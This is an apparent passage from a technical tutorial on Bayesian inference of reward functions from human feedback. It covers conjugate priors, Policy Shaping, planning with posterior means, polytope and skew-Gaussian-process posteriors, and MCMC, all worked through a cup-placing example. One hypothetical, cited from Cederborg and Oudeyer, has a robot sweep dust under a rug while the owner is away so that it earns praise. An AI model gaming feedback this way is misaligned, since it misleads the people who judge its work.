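The first answer doesn't change the probability that the teacher is indifferent, because an indifferent teacher says "table" half the time and the learner expected "table" with probability 0.5. By the second question, the learner expects "table" with probability 0.65. An indifferent teacher would still say it only half the time, so a second "table" lowers the probability of indifference.

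The learner's beliefs about the sink stay where they were, at 0.5. The likelihood depends only on the rewards of the table and the floor, so two candidates that differ only in the sink, such as (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), change by the same factor. This also relies on the independent rewards in the prior. If the learner had started out believing that people who dislike cups on the floor usually want them washed, an answer about the floor would have told it something about the sink. Ramachandran and Amir use a prior with such links for adventure games, where neighbouring states are likely to have related rewards. (Whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has picked up the treasure.)

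If an event is equally probable under every candidate reward function, its probability cancels when the learner applies Bayes' rule. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove this for the transition probabilities in a demonstration, if the learner knows them. For example, a cup that the teacher puts on the cluttered table falls with probability 0.1 whatever the teacher wanted. If it falls, the learner should update on the teacher's decision to use the table and ignore the fall.

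Feedback can't help a learner choose between candidate reward functions that predict the same feedback. Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine a robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants a clean apartment or one that looks clean. If it sweeps the dust under the rug while the owner is out, both candidates predict praise, so the praise doesn't change the robot's beliefs about which is right. If the owner is watching, the candidates predict different reactions.

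A learner that is unsure of the teacher model can use the same steps on pairs. It gives a probability to each combination of a reward function and a teacher model, updates them all, and adds up the probabilities of the pairs that share a reward function. (The formula that Cederborg and Oudeyer print for this multiplies by the prior twice, but their description in words is correct.) In the cup example, suppose the learner gives even odds to $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, where $\beta = 0$ means that the teacher answers at random. One answer doesn't change these odds. Two identical answers raise the probability of $\beta = 2$ to 0.56, and two contradictory ones lower it to 0.42. The learner is also more cautious about the cup. After two answers of "table", it gives a probability of only 0.45 to the table being better, compared with 0.60 when it was sure of $\beta = 2$. It has to keep the probabilities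 of the pairs for later feedback, because its beliefs about the reward and about the teacher now depend on each other.

### Presses and ratings

For some combinations of prior and teacher model, the learner can compute the posterior without listing the possible reward functions. The posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, so the learner only has to change two numbers. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate.

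Suppose the teacher presses "good" for a cup in the sink with a fixed but unknown probability $\theta$, and "bad" otherwise. If every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after $g$ good and $b$ bad presses the posterior density is proportional to $\theta^g (1-\theta)^b$. This is a Beta distribution with parameters $g+1$ and $b+1$, and its mean is

$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

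Seven good presses and three bad ones give Beta(8, 4), whose mean of 0.67 is a little below the observed rate of 0.7 because the prior counts as one extra press of each kind. The probability that the teacher approves more often than not is 0.89. If the next press is good, the learner adds one to the first parameter to get Beta(9, 4).

So far this is only a press rate. To turn it into a reward, the learner needs a teacher model. If the presses judge the state against a standard of 0.5, with $\beta = 2$, then

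$$R(S) = 0.5 + \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

The posterior mean of this reward can also be computed exactly. For Beta(8, 4), the mean of the logarithm is $\frac14 + \frac15 + \frac16 + \frac17 = 0.76$, so the mean reward is 0.88. Putting the mean press rate of 0.67 into the formula would give 0.85, which is slightly too low because the formula isn't linear. The uniform prior makes rewards near the teacher's standard more likely than rewards far from it, so it is less neutral than it looks.

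For numerical ratings with normal noise, the conjugate prior is a normal distribution. Let the prior have mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$, and let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$. After ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the same state, the posterior is normal with variance $v$ and mean $m$:

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{v_0} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m = v\left(\frac{m_0}{v_0} + \frac{y_1 + \dots + y_n}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

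The reciprocal of a variance is called the precision, and precisions add. Starting from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a noise variance of 0.5, each rating adds 2 to the precision:

| Rating | Precision | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The average rating is 0.8. The posterior mean is six sevenths of that, because the prior has mean zero and contributes one seventh of the total precision. The order of the ratings does not affect the posterior mean.

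The posterior variance depends on the number of ratings but not on their values. Ratings of 5, −3 and 0.4 would have left the learner with the same mean and the same confidence, even though a teacher with a noise variance of 0.5 is very unlikely to produce them. The learner could detect this only if it treated the noise variance as unknown too.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also model the rewards that a demonstrator receives along the way. The learner cannot see these rewards, so their method samples them at random, then uses a conjugate prior to make updating the reward function simple. Here the teacher reports the rewards directly, with noise, so no sampling is needed.

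### Labels for actions

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, do without a reward function for the teacher's feedback. They take each press as a label on the action just performed, correct with probability $C$, the consistency. If the action was right, then $r$ good labels and $w$ bad ones have a probability proportional to $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it was wrong, the exponents change places. With even prior odds, dividing both by their common factors leaves only the difference $\Delta = r - w$:

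$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$ and two more good labels than bad, this is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94$. With $C = 0.55$, the same labels give only 0.60, and the learner would need 14 more good labels than bad to reach 0.94.

If $C$ is treated as known, two good labels and no bad ones count exactly as much as twelve good and ten bad. This is odd, because a teacher with a consistency of 0.8 should make four or five mistakes in 22 labels, and the second record contains at least ten. The Beta model distinguishes the two records, with mean press rates of 0.75 and 0.54.

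If the learner knows that only one action in a state is right, then praise for one action makes the others less likely to be right. Suppose three actions have surpluses of 2, 1 and 0. If the learner judges each action separately, with $C = 0.8$, their probabilities of being right are 0.94, 0.80 and 0.50. If exactly one can be right, the odds are 16 to 4 to 1, and the probabilities are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. Griffith and colleagues assume exactly one right action in their experiments.

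A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that counting labels turns them back into values, which the method is supposed to avoid. The learner does reduce the labels to a number, but it uses that number as the exponent of a probability. With a surplus of a hundred, the probability that the action is right is therefore close to 1. A learner that added up rewards would instead value that action fifty times as highly as one with a surplus of two.

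Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. The learner also received the game's own rewards. It multiplied the action probabilities from the two sources, which is the Bayesian way to combine them if they are independent. On a scale where 0 is the same learner without feedback, the method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when the teacher commented on every step and was always right. The best competing method, which turned the labels into a bonus for the action, scored 0.58. When the teacher commented on half the steps with a consistency of 0.8, the method scored 0.22 in Frogger, compared with 0.09 for that competing method, but only 0.13 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.25.

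A wrong value of $C$ did less harm than one might expect. With a true consistency of 0.8, a learner that assumed 0.55 did about as well as one without feedback. A learner that assumed 1.0, and so took a surplus of one label as proof, learned faster in both games. Griffith and colleagues warn that assuming 1.0 could lead to a bad policy where feedback is rare. The learner could also use the game's rewards to correct its mistakes, which a learner with only the teacher's feedback could not do.

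The formula does not use the teacher's silence, though *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) notes that Cederborg and others later studied how to interpret it within Policy Shaping. The labels also give no information about states in which the teacher gave none. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network on the feedback to generalize it to new states, but this means giving up the exact formula.

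### Acting on the posterior

A learner that has a posterior over reward functions still needs a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir's result, that it should plan with the mean reward of each state, takes a few lines to derive. For a policy $\pi$, let $M_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Write the rewards as a vector $R$ and the expected totals from each starting state as a vector $V^\pi$. The total from a state is its own reward plus the discounted total from wherever the learner goes next, so

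$$V^\pi = R + \gamma M_\pi V^\pi, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma M_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Let $w_\pi(s)$ be the row of the inverse matrix that belongs to state $s$. It holds the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted, and doesn't depend on the rewards. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[w_\pi(s) \cdot R\right] = w_\pi(s) \cdot \mathbb{E}[R].$$

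The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary decision process whose rewards are the posterior means. The best policy in that process is also the best on average over the posterior, so the learner solves one planning problem instead of one for each candidate reward function.

After the two answers of "table", the mean rewards are 0.80 for the table, 0.50 for the sink and 0.20 for the floor. With $\gamma = 0.95$, putting the cup down on the cluttered table is worth $0.855 \times 0.80 + 0.095 \times 0.20 = 0.70$. Taking it to the sink is worth 0.45 and dropping it on the floor 0.19, so the robot uses the table.

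The derivation only works if the transitions are known, because $w_\pi(s)$ must be the same for every candidate. If the learner is also unsure how cluttered the table is, and its beliefs about the clutter and the rewards depend on each other, it can't average the two separately.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly than this argument allows. They measure loss by combining the shortfalls from the best policy in every starting state with any $p$-norm. The proof works for $p = 1$, which adds the shortfalls, but the theorem can fail for $p = 2$, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. In one starting state, action $a$ falls short by 1 under the first candidate, and action $b$ falls short by 1 under the second. In another starting state, the action with the best average falls short by 1 under the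 second candidate. With $p = 1$, the average loss is 0.65 with $a$ and 0.70 with $b$, so planning with the mean reward selects $a$. With $p = 2$, the average loss is still 0.65 with $a$ but only $0.35\sqrt{2} \approx 0.49$ with $b$, because both of the shortfalls with $b$ occur under the same candidate.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) object to using the posterior mean because the policy it leads to can contradict the teacher. Their example is a row of five states with true rewards 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the left end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy always tries to go right, and the teacher demonstrates this in every state. The learner already knows the three middle rewards, and its prior for the other two is centred on the truth. The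 best policy for the posterior mean still chooses the jump in the leftmost state, and with a uniform prior it also does so in the next state. The most probable reward function gives the correct policy in both cases.

This doesn't refute the theorem. The posterior includes reward functions under which the teacher's demonstration was a mistake, and at a finite $\beta$ they keep enough probability that the teacher's policy is not optimal under the mean. The problem would vanish if the learner assumed the teacher was infallible because, as Choi and Kim point out, the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, and their average is also a solution. A learner that overrules a good teacher in this way probably has too low a $\beta$ or a poor prior. The most probable reward function avoids the error here, but it is not in general the better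 guide to expected value.

Planning with the mean reward is also wrong if the learner can still ask. Before any feedback, the robot's best option was the table, worth 0.475. If it could first ask, without losing any reward, whether the teacher wants the cup in the sink, and get a truthful answer, it would go to the sink after a yes and use the table after a no. This plan is worth $(0.9025 + 0.475)/2 = 0.69$ on average. Planning with the current mean rewards gives the question no value, because it leaves out that the learner could act differently after different answers.

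The mean also doesn't suit a designer who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes. Ignoring clutter and discounting, suppose the sink is certainly worth 0.6 to the teacher, while the table is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The table has the higher mean, but there is a 30% chance that the teacher gets nothing from it. A cautious designer might instead choose a policy whose loss stays below some limit with 95% posterior probability, but the learner needs the whole posterior to find one.

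### How fast the list grows

If each of $n$ states can have one of $k$ reward values, there are $k^n$ candidate reward functions. The cup example had three end states with two possible values each, which gave eight candidates. With eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, it would have 1,331. On the nine-tile grid from the dog-training experiments, five values per tile give 1,953,125 candidates, which a computer can still handle. A hundred states with ten values each give $10^{100}$, too many for any computer to list.

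For each piece of feedback, the learner must compute the likelihood under every candidate reward function. This takes a line of arithmetic for ratings and comparisons of states. For demonstrations, the learner must solve a planning problem for each candidate, but it can store the resulting Q-values and reuse them for later demonstrations in the same environment.

The learner can sometimes avoid keeping the full list of reward functions. If the states' rewards are independent under the prior and each rating concerns a single state, the rewards remain independent after the ratings. A hundred states with ten possible values each then need only a hundred separate lists of ten. A comparison makes the rewards of two states dependent, so the learner must keep a joint list for those two. In the cup example, it could have kept four combinations for the table and floor and two values for the sink.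 Demonstrations remove most of this reduction, because a Q-value can depend on the reward of every state the learner might reach.

When the learner cannot keep the full list of candidates, Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest keeping a limited number. The learner drops those that predict new feedback badly and replaces them with altered copies of those that predict it well, while trying to keep the candidates from becoming too similar. If the teacher model is also unknown, the learner can alternate between using its current guess about the preferences to improve the teacher model and using the teacher model to improve that guess. They also describe a much cruder rule, in which the learner gives a point to whichever teacher model came closest to predicting the latest feedback and relies on the model with the most points. They consider even this better than a fixed interpretation of feedback, but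 they report no experiments with any of these procedures.

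## Exact answers for continuous rewards and comparisons

If a reward can be any number in a range, the learner cannot list the candidates. When the teacher's feedback consists of comparisons, the learner can still compute the posterior exactly under some priors and teacher models, using volumes or normal distributions.

### A teacher who never errs

Suppose each of the cup's three end states can have any reward between 0 and 1. A candidate reward function is then a point in a cube of side 1, with one axis for the table, one for the sink and one for the floor. Suppose also that the prior is uniform, so a region's probability equals its volume, and that the teacher always names the better of two options.

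The plane $R(T) = R(F)$ cuts the cube in half. If the teacher prefers the table to the floor, Bayes' rule removes the half where the floor is better and doubles the density in the other half. If the teacher also prefers the table to the sink, only the points where the table has the largest reward remain. They make up a third of the cube, because each of the three coordinates is the largest in a third of it, and the posterior is still uniform over them.

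| Answers so far | Share of the cube left | Mean of T | Mean of S | Mean of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T over F | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| also T over S | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| also S over F | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The second answer raises the floor's mean reward from 1/3 to 3/8, although it didn't concern the floor. It makes a high reward for the table more likely, which allows higher values for the floor's reward, since that must be below the table's.

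*Exact Bayesian Pairwise Preference Learning and Inference on the Uniform Convex Polytope* (Sanner and Abbasnejad, 2011) treats a more general case. The teacher's utility for an item is a weighted sum of the item's attributes, and the learner has a uniform prior over the weights within some bounds. A teacher who prefers an item with attributes (2, 5) to one with (3, 4) must give the second attribute more weight than the first, so each comparison again cuts the space of weights along a plane. After any number of cuts, the posterior is uniform on a convex polytope, a body with flat faces and no dents. Comparisons between courses of events fit this model too, because their totals are weighted sums of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a choice between carrying the cup to the sink and putting it down on the cluttered table cuts along the plane $0.9025\,R(S) = 0.855\,R(T) + 0.095\,R(F)$.

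Comparisons between single states reveal only the order of their rewards. After the three tabulated answers, the learner knows the whole order, and no further question of this type would tell it anything new. The means are evenly spaced only because the prior is uniform. To find out how far apart the rewards are, the learner has to ask about gambles. Suppose it offers the teacher a choice between the sink for certain and a coin toss between the table and the floor. If the teacher chooses the sink, $R(S)$ lies above the midpoint of the other two rewards. Its mean rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the other means don't change.

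*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) uses gambles to learn a curved utility function of one quantity, such as money. The method replaces the curve with straight segments between breakpoints and treats the rise in utility over each segment as an unknown. The expected utility of a gamble is a weighted sum of these rises, so comparing two gambles again gives a linear cut. Every outcome in the gambles must be a breakpoint, because between breakpoints the straight segments could misrepresent which gamble the teacher prefers.

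### Removing one reward at a time

To act, the learner needs the mean rewards, which are integrals over the polytope. Sanner and Abbasnejad (2012), in *Symbolic Variable Elimination for Discrete and Continuous Graphical Models*, describe how to compute such integrals exactly by removing one variable at a time.

Write $t$, $s$ and $f$ for the rewards of the table, the sink and the floor. After "T over F" and "T over S", the constraints on $f$ are that it is at least 0 and at most $t$. Integrating 1 between these bounds gives $t$, and the sink contributes another factor of $t$ in the same way. The volume is therefore

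$$\int_0^1 \int_0^t \int_0^t df\, ds\, dt = \int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \frac13.$$

To find the table's mean reward, the learner integrates $t \cdot t^2$ instead, which gives 1/4, and divides by the volume to get 3/4. For the floor, the inner integral of $f$ is $t^2/2$, so the total is $\int_0^1 t^3/2\, dt = 1/8$, and dividing by the volume gives a mean of 3/8.

If the learner removes $t$ first, it must carry two formulas into the next step instead of one. The lower bound on $t$ is the larger of $s$ and $f$, so the result is $1-s$ where $s > f$ and $1-f$ elsewhere. The volume is still 1/3. In general, a variable may have several lower and several upper bounds. The method splits the space according to which lower bound is highest and which upper bound is lowest, integrates the polynomial in each part, and sets the result to zero wherever the highest lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound. This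 always produces polynomials on pieces with flat boundaries, so the learner can remove the next variable the same way.

However, Sanner and Abbasnejad note that in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of operations, and that a single integral can easily take tens or hundreds of elementary operations on these case lists. They store the cases in a diagram that shares repeated parts, and use linear programming to delete cases that no point satisfies. With these techniques, all their queries about tracking a moving object took less than a minute, though the models in that test had only a handful of variables.

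A better data structure cannot fully remove the difficulty. Under the uniform prior on the cube, each order of $n$ states takes up the same volume, $1/n!$. The volume left after some comparisons is therefore the number of orders that agree with them, divided by $n!$. For the cup, two of the six orders put the table first, which again gives one third. With twenty states there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. *Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences* restates a theorem that counting the orders consistent with a set of comparisons is #P-complete. Counting them is therefore as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method does this in polynomial time.

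### One wrong answer

Suppose the teacher likes the table best and the floor least. The teacher correctly reports preferring the table to the sink and the sink to the floor, but then presses the wrong key and reports preferring the floor to the table. As with the contradictory answers on Monday and Tuesday, only a teacher with no preference among the three fits every answer. Such ties have zero volume in the cube, so the polytope is effectively empty and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

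An error is harder to notice if the teacher's first answer is the wrong one. It leaves a nonempty polytope that doesn't contain the teacher's true rewards, and the learner keeps refining it until a later answer contradicts the first. Even a teacher who errs one time in twenty has only a 36% chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row.

As with a finite $\beta$, a likelihood that never reaches zero prevents this, which is partly why *Preference Construction* (2025) recommends the Bayesian approach. *Linear-time Gibbs Sampling in Piecewise Graphical Models* (Afshar, Sanner and Abbasnejad, 2015) uses the simplest version, in which the teacher names the worse option with a fixed probability $\eta$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and the teacher picks the table over both the floor and the sink, the likelihood is 0.81 where the table is best, 0.09 where it is second and 0.01 where it is last. Each of these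 regions is a third of the cube, so their posterior probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The mean reward of the table is 0.72, a little below the 0.75 for an infallible teacher.

But now the learner must keep both sides of every cut. Ignoring ties, $n$ answers can divide the space into as many as $2^n$ pieces, each with its own density. There are often far fewer. In three dimensions, for example, ten planes through the origin make at most 92 pieces rather than 1,024. Afshar and colleagues take this into account, but the count still grows quickly with many attributes and many answers, and they conclude that exact symbolic methods "rapidly become intractable". A fixed error rate is also implausible, since people make more mistakes when the options are close.

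### Normal priors and probit answers

In the probit model, the error rate does depend on how close the options are. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, show that the posterior then has an exact form if the prior is a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. To specify one, the designer chooses a mean for each state and a covariance for each pair of states. If a list of numbers $x$ describes each state, a common choice of covariance is

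$$k(x, x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

so that states with similar descriptions have similar rewards. The variance $\tau^2$ sets the scale of the rewards, and the length scale $\ell$ determines how far apart two states must be before their rewards are nearly independent.

Let $r$ be the vector of rewards of the $n$ states that the teacher has compared, with prior mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $K$. Each of the $m$ answers is a row of a matrix $W$, with +1 for the state the teacher chose, −1 for the state the teacher rejected and 0 elsewhere. Each entry of $Wr$ is then the reward of the chosen state minus that of the rejected one. Benavoli and colleagues set the noise variance of each silent rating to 1/2, so that an answer has probability $\Phi(d)$, where $d$ is its entry in $Wr$. Fixing the variance loses no generality, because comparisons depend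 only on the size of the rewards relative to the noise.

The derivation becomes short once each answer is written as the sign of a noisy difference. The teacher gives answer $i$ when $z_i = (Wr)_i + \varepsilon_i$ is positive, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. Before any answers, $r$ and $z$ are jointly normal. The vector $z$ has mean $W\mu$ and covariance $WKW^\top + I$, and its covariance with $r$ is $KW^\top$. The posterior is the distribution of $r$ given that every entry of $z$ is positive. Bayes' rule gives its density as

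$$p(r \mid \text{answers}) = \phi_n(r - \mu;\, K)\; \frac{\Phi_m(Wr;\, I)}{\Phi_m(W\mu;\, WKW^\top + I)}.$$

Here $\phi_n(\,\cdot\,; K)$ is the normal density with mean zero and covariance $K$, and $\Phi_m(a; M)$ is the probability that a normal vector with mean zero and covariance $M$ lies below $a$ in every entry. The numerator is the product of the $m$ answer probabilities, and the denominator is the normalising constant.

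Statisticians already had a name for this distribution, the unified skew-normal. It has five parameters:

| Parameter | Value after $m$ comparisons |
|---|---|
| Location | $\mu$, as in the prior |
| Scale | $K$, as in the prior |
| Skewness matrix | $D^{-1} K W^\top$, where $D$ holds the prior standard deviations on its diagonal |
| Truncation point | $W\mu$ |
| Covariance of the noisy differences | $WKW^\top + I$ |

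The location and scale stay at their prior values, and all the information from the answers is in the other three parameters. The same formula holds for any finite set of states, including states the teacher has not judged, once $K$ includes them and $W$ has columns of zeros for them. The posterior over the whole reward function is therefore a skew Gaussian process, which means that the rewards of any finite set of states are jointly skew-normal. (The theorem that Benavoli and colleagues print for new states omits the factor $D^{-1}$, which makes no difference when the prior standard deviations are 1.)

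The proof does not require each row of $W$ to contain a single +1 and a single −1. For a comparison of two courses of events, the row contains the discounted visits. For a press of the "good" button, read as a judgment that the state is worth more than zero, the row contains a single +1. Benavoli and colleagues use such rows in a manufacturing example, where some machine settings produce nothing to compare. In *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), they extend the result to numerical ratings with normal noise, so the learner can combine ratings, presses and comparisons in one exact posterior.

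The argument requires normal errors. With the logistic model, $r$ and $z$ are not jointly normal, so the formula fails. This limitation matters because a probit learner overreacts when the teacher accidentally answers an obvious question wrong. The formula also fails for demonstrations under the usual model, where Q-values depend on the best later action and so aren't weighted sums of the rewards.

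A teacher who never makes mistakes is a limiting case. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) writes error-free comparisons as the condition that every entry of $Wr$ is positive. The posterior is then the normal prior restricted to a region bounded by planes, the counterpart of the uniform distribution over a polytope.

### One comparison, worked through

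Let the rewards of the sink and the table have independent standard normal priors, and suppose the teacher prefers the sink. The difference $d = R(S) - R(T)$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2. By symmetry, the probability of this answer before it came was 1/2, so the posterior density is

$$p(d \mid S \succ T) = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi(d),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This is a skew-normal distribution with location 0, scale $\sqrt2$ and skew parameter $\alpha = \sqrt2$. With $\delta = \alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2} = \sqrt{2/3}$, the standard formulas give

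$$\text{mean} = \sqrt2\,\delta\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = 0.92, \qquad \text{sd} = \sqrt{2\left(1 - \frac{2\delta^2}{\pi}\right)} = 1.07,$$

$$P(d > 0 \mid S \succ T) = \frac12 + \frac{\arctan \alpha}{\pi} = 0.80.$$

After one answer, the learner gives a probability of 0.80 to the sink being better. The density is skewed to the right (skewness 0.27) because the answer reduced the density of negative values more than that of positive ones. A normal distribution fitted to the peak would be centred on 0.77 instead of the mean, 0.92. The sink's mean reward is 0.46 and the table's is −0.46. The two rewards were independent before the answer but now have a correlation of 0.27, so if the table turns out to be good, the sink is probably good too.

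If the learner asks again, it expects the same answer with probability 0.73. After a second answer of "sink", the probability that the sink is better rises to 0.92.

### What the exact formula leaves to compute

The normalising constant was 1/2 for one comparison. For two, it was a two-dimensional normal probability, which an arcsine formula gives when the prior means are equal. In general, the constant $\Phi_m(W\mu; WKW^\top + I)$ is a normal integral with one dimension per comparison, and beyond three dimensions it has no simple formula except in special cases. The answer is exact in the sense that the learner knows which distribution it has, but it must still compute means and probabilities numerically, usually by sampling.

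The derivation suggests how to sample. The learner draws a vector $z$ from its normal distribution restricted to positive values, then draws the rewards given $z$:

$$r = \mu + KW^\top(WKW^\top + I)^{-1}(z - W\mu) + e,$$

where $e$ is normal noise with mean zero and covariance $K - KW^\top(WKW^\top + I)^{-1}WK$. Only the first step is difficult. Drawing ordinary normal vectors and keeping those with no negative entry is hopeless for long records: with twenty comparisons of separate pairs and equal prior means, about one draw in a million survives. Benavoli and colleagues use linear elliptical slice sampling, which works out in advance which part of a curve through the current point satisfies the constraints and moves only within that part, so it never rejects a draw. The learner can reuse the same draws of $z$ for every new state.

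The constant matters when the learner has to choose the prior's length scale and variance. Benavoli and colleagues pick the values that make the answers most probable. For long records, they split the answers into blocks of 30 and maximise a lower bound: the sum of the blocks' probabilities, minus the number of blocks, plus one. With a prior mean of zero, no block can have a probability above 1/2, so with two or more blocks this bound never exceeds zero. It may still rank length scales sensibly, but it is no longer an estimate of the constant. Niederman (2025) works with the same posterior in *Fullrank*, a program that ranks items from noisy comparisons, and found that computing the full posterior's entropy was prohibitively slow because it takes so many normal integrals.

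### Tests against a normal approximation

Earlier work on comparisons with Gaussian process priors usually used Laplace's method to approximate the posterior with a normal distribution. Benavoli and colleagues tested how much error this introduces. In their first test, a state is a single number $x$ and the hidden reward is $\cos(5x) + e^{-x^2/2}$, which is highest at $x = 0$. The exact and approximate learners had the same prior and the same seven comparisons. The state 0.18 had won both of its comparisons, yet at 0.19 the normal approximation gave far too low a mean reward and far too narrow a range of plausible rewards.

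They then let the learners ask more questions, each comparing the best state so far with a new one chosen by the upper end of the 95% credible interval for its advantage. From the second question on, the exact posterior put the best state very close to the true maximum, while the approximation put it at the edge of the range. The skewness of the differences reached −1.3, much larger in magnitude than the 0.27 in the one-comparison example.

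The larger test used six standard functions of one to six variables. Each run began with ten random comparisons and had a limit of 100, and the researchers did 20 runs with each of four rules for choosing the next question. The learner with the exact posterior found better states on all six functions under every rule, with a lower median computing time. Both learners used 2,000 samples to evaluate the rules, so the advantage did not come from extra randomness in one of them. Benavoli and colleagues report in *A unified framework* that the exact posterior also beat expectation propagation, a more accurate way of fitting a normal distribution.

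These results are consistent, but they probably overstate what a learner would gain with a real teacher. The simulated teacher in the first test never made a mistake, and a normal distribution fits worst in that case because the answers cut the prior off sharply. The published prior variance of 0.02 is also puzzling. It cannot be on the same scale as the noise variance of 1/2, since rewards that small relative to the noise would leave the posterior almost symmetric. The tests also scored learners only on how quickly they found a good state, not on how accurately they inferred the whole reward function.

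### States the teacher never judged

The covariance in the prior lets a learner infer the rewards of states that never came up. Suppose the cup could also go in a fourth place, a drying rack next to the sink. The rack's reward has a standard normal prior and a correlation of 0.8 with the sink's reward, but none with the table's. Under the covariance function above, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about two thirds of the length scale.

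The teacher again prefers the sink to the table. The noisy difference $z$ has variance 3, and its mean, given that it is positive, is $\sqrt{3}\sqrt{2/\pi} = 1.38$. The prior covariance of $z$ is 1 with the sink's reward, 0.8 with the rack's and −1 with the table's. Each mean reward changes by its covariance with $z$ times 1.38/3, which gives 0.46 for the sink, 0.37 for the rack and −0.46 for the table. The learner now assigns a probability of 0.76 that the teacher prefers the rack to the table, though the teacher has never judged the rack. If the rack and the sink were uncorrelated, the probability would still be 0.63, because the comparison lowered the table's mean reward.

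With the uniform prior on the cube, "S over T" would not change the mean reward of the rack. Linear utilities over attributes do carry judgments from one item to another, because the same weights apply to every item. In both cases the generalisation comes from an assumption the designer made before any feedback. If the teacher dislikes drying racks, each answer in favour of the sink raises the learner's estimate for the rack, and only a question about the rack corrects it.

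## Why exact inference fails in larger problems, and sampling as a substitute

Every exact answer so far depended on something convenient: a short list of candidates, answers that cut the space along planes, or normally distributed errors. Now let each of $N$ states have any reward, and let the teacher demonstrate the task. Bayes' rule gives the posterior density as

$$p(R \mid \xi) = \frac{p(R) \displaystyle\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi} \frac{\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q_R(s,b))}}{\displaystyle\int p(R') \prod_{(s,a)\in\xi} \frac{\exp(\beta Q_{R'}(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q_{R'}(s,b))}\, dR'}.$$

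The learner faces three obstacles in computing this posterior. One is the integral in the denominator, which runs over all reward functions and has a dimension for every state. The best policy differs between regions of this space, so no simple formula for volumes or normal distributions gives the integral's value.

Another difficulty is that the learner must still solve a planning problem to find $Q_R$ for each reward function it considers. This takes a few multiplications for the cup, but it can take days for a video game.

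The remaining obstacle is the sum over $b$, which covers everything the teacher could have done. When each state has only a few actions, this sum is easy to compute once the Q-values are known. But a teacher who guides a robot arm by hand chooses a whole path, and the sum becomes an integral over every path the arm could have taken. Even 20 steps with four actions each allow about $10^{12}$ sequences. The sum depends on $R$, so it doesn't cancel when the learner compares two reward functions.

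Statisticians call a posterior doubly intractable if the learner can evaluate neither the integral over reward functions nor the sum over the teacher's options. Sampling from the posterior removes the need to evaluate the integral. Most of the methods below differ in how they handle planning and the teacher's options.

### A walk that needs no normalising constant

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is higher. In the earlier case, where the teacher preferred the sink to the table once, the posterior density of the difference $d = R(S) - R(T)$ is proportional to $\exp(-d^2/4)\,\Phi(d)$. Suppose the learner knows this expression but not its normalizing constant, and walks on the whole numbers.

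At each step, the sampler tosses a coin to propose a move left or right, then divides the height at the proposed place by the height at the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, the sampler moves. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, it counts the current place again.

| $d$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
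| Probability of accepting a step to the right | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Share of time in the long run | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

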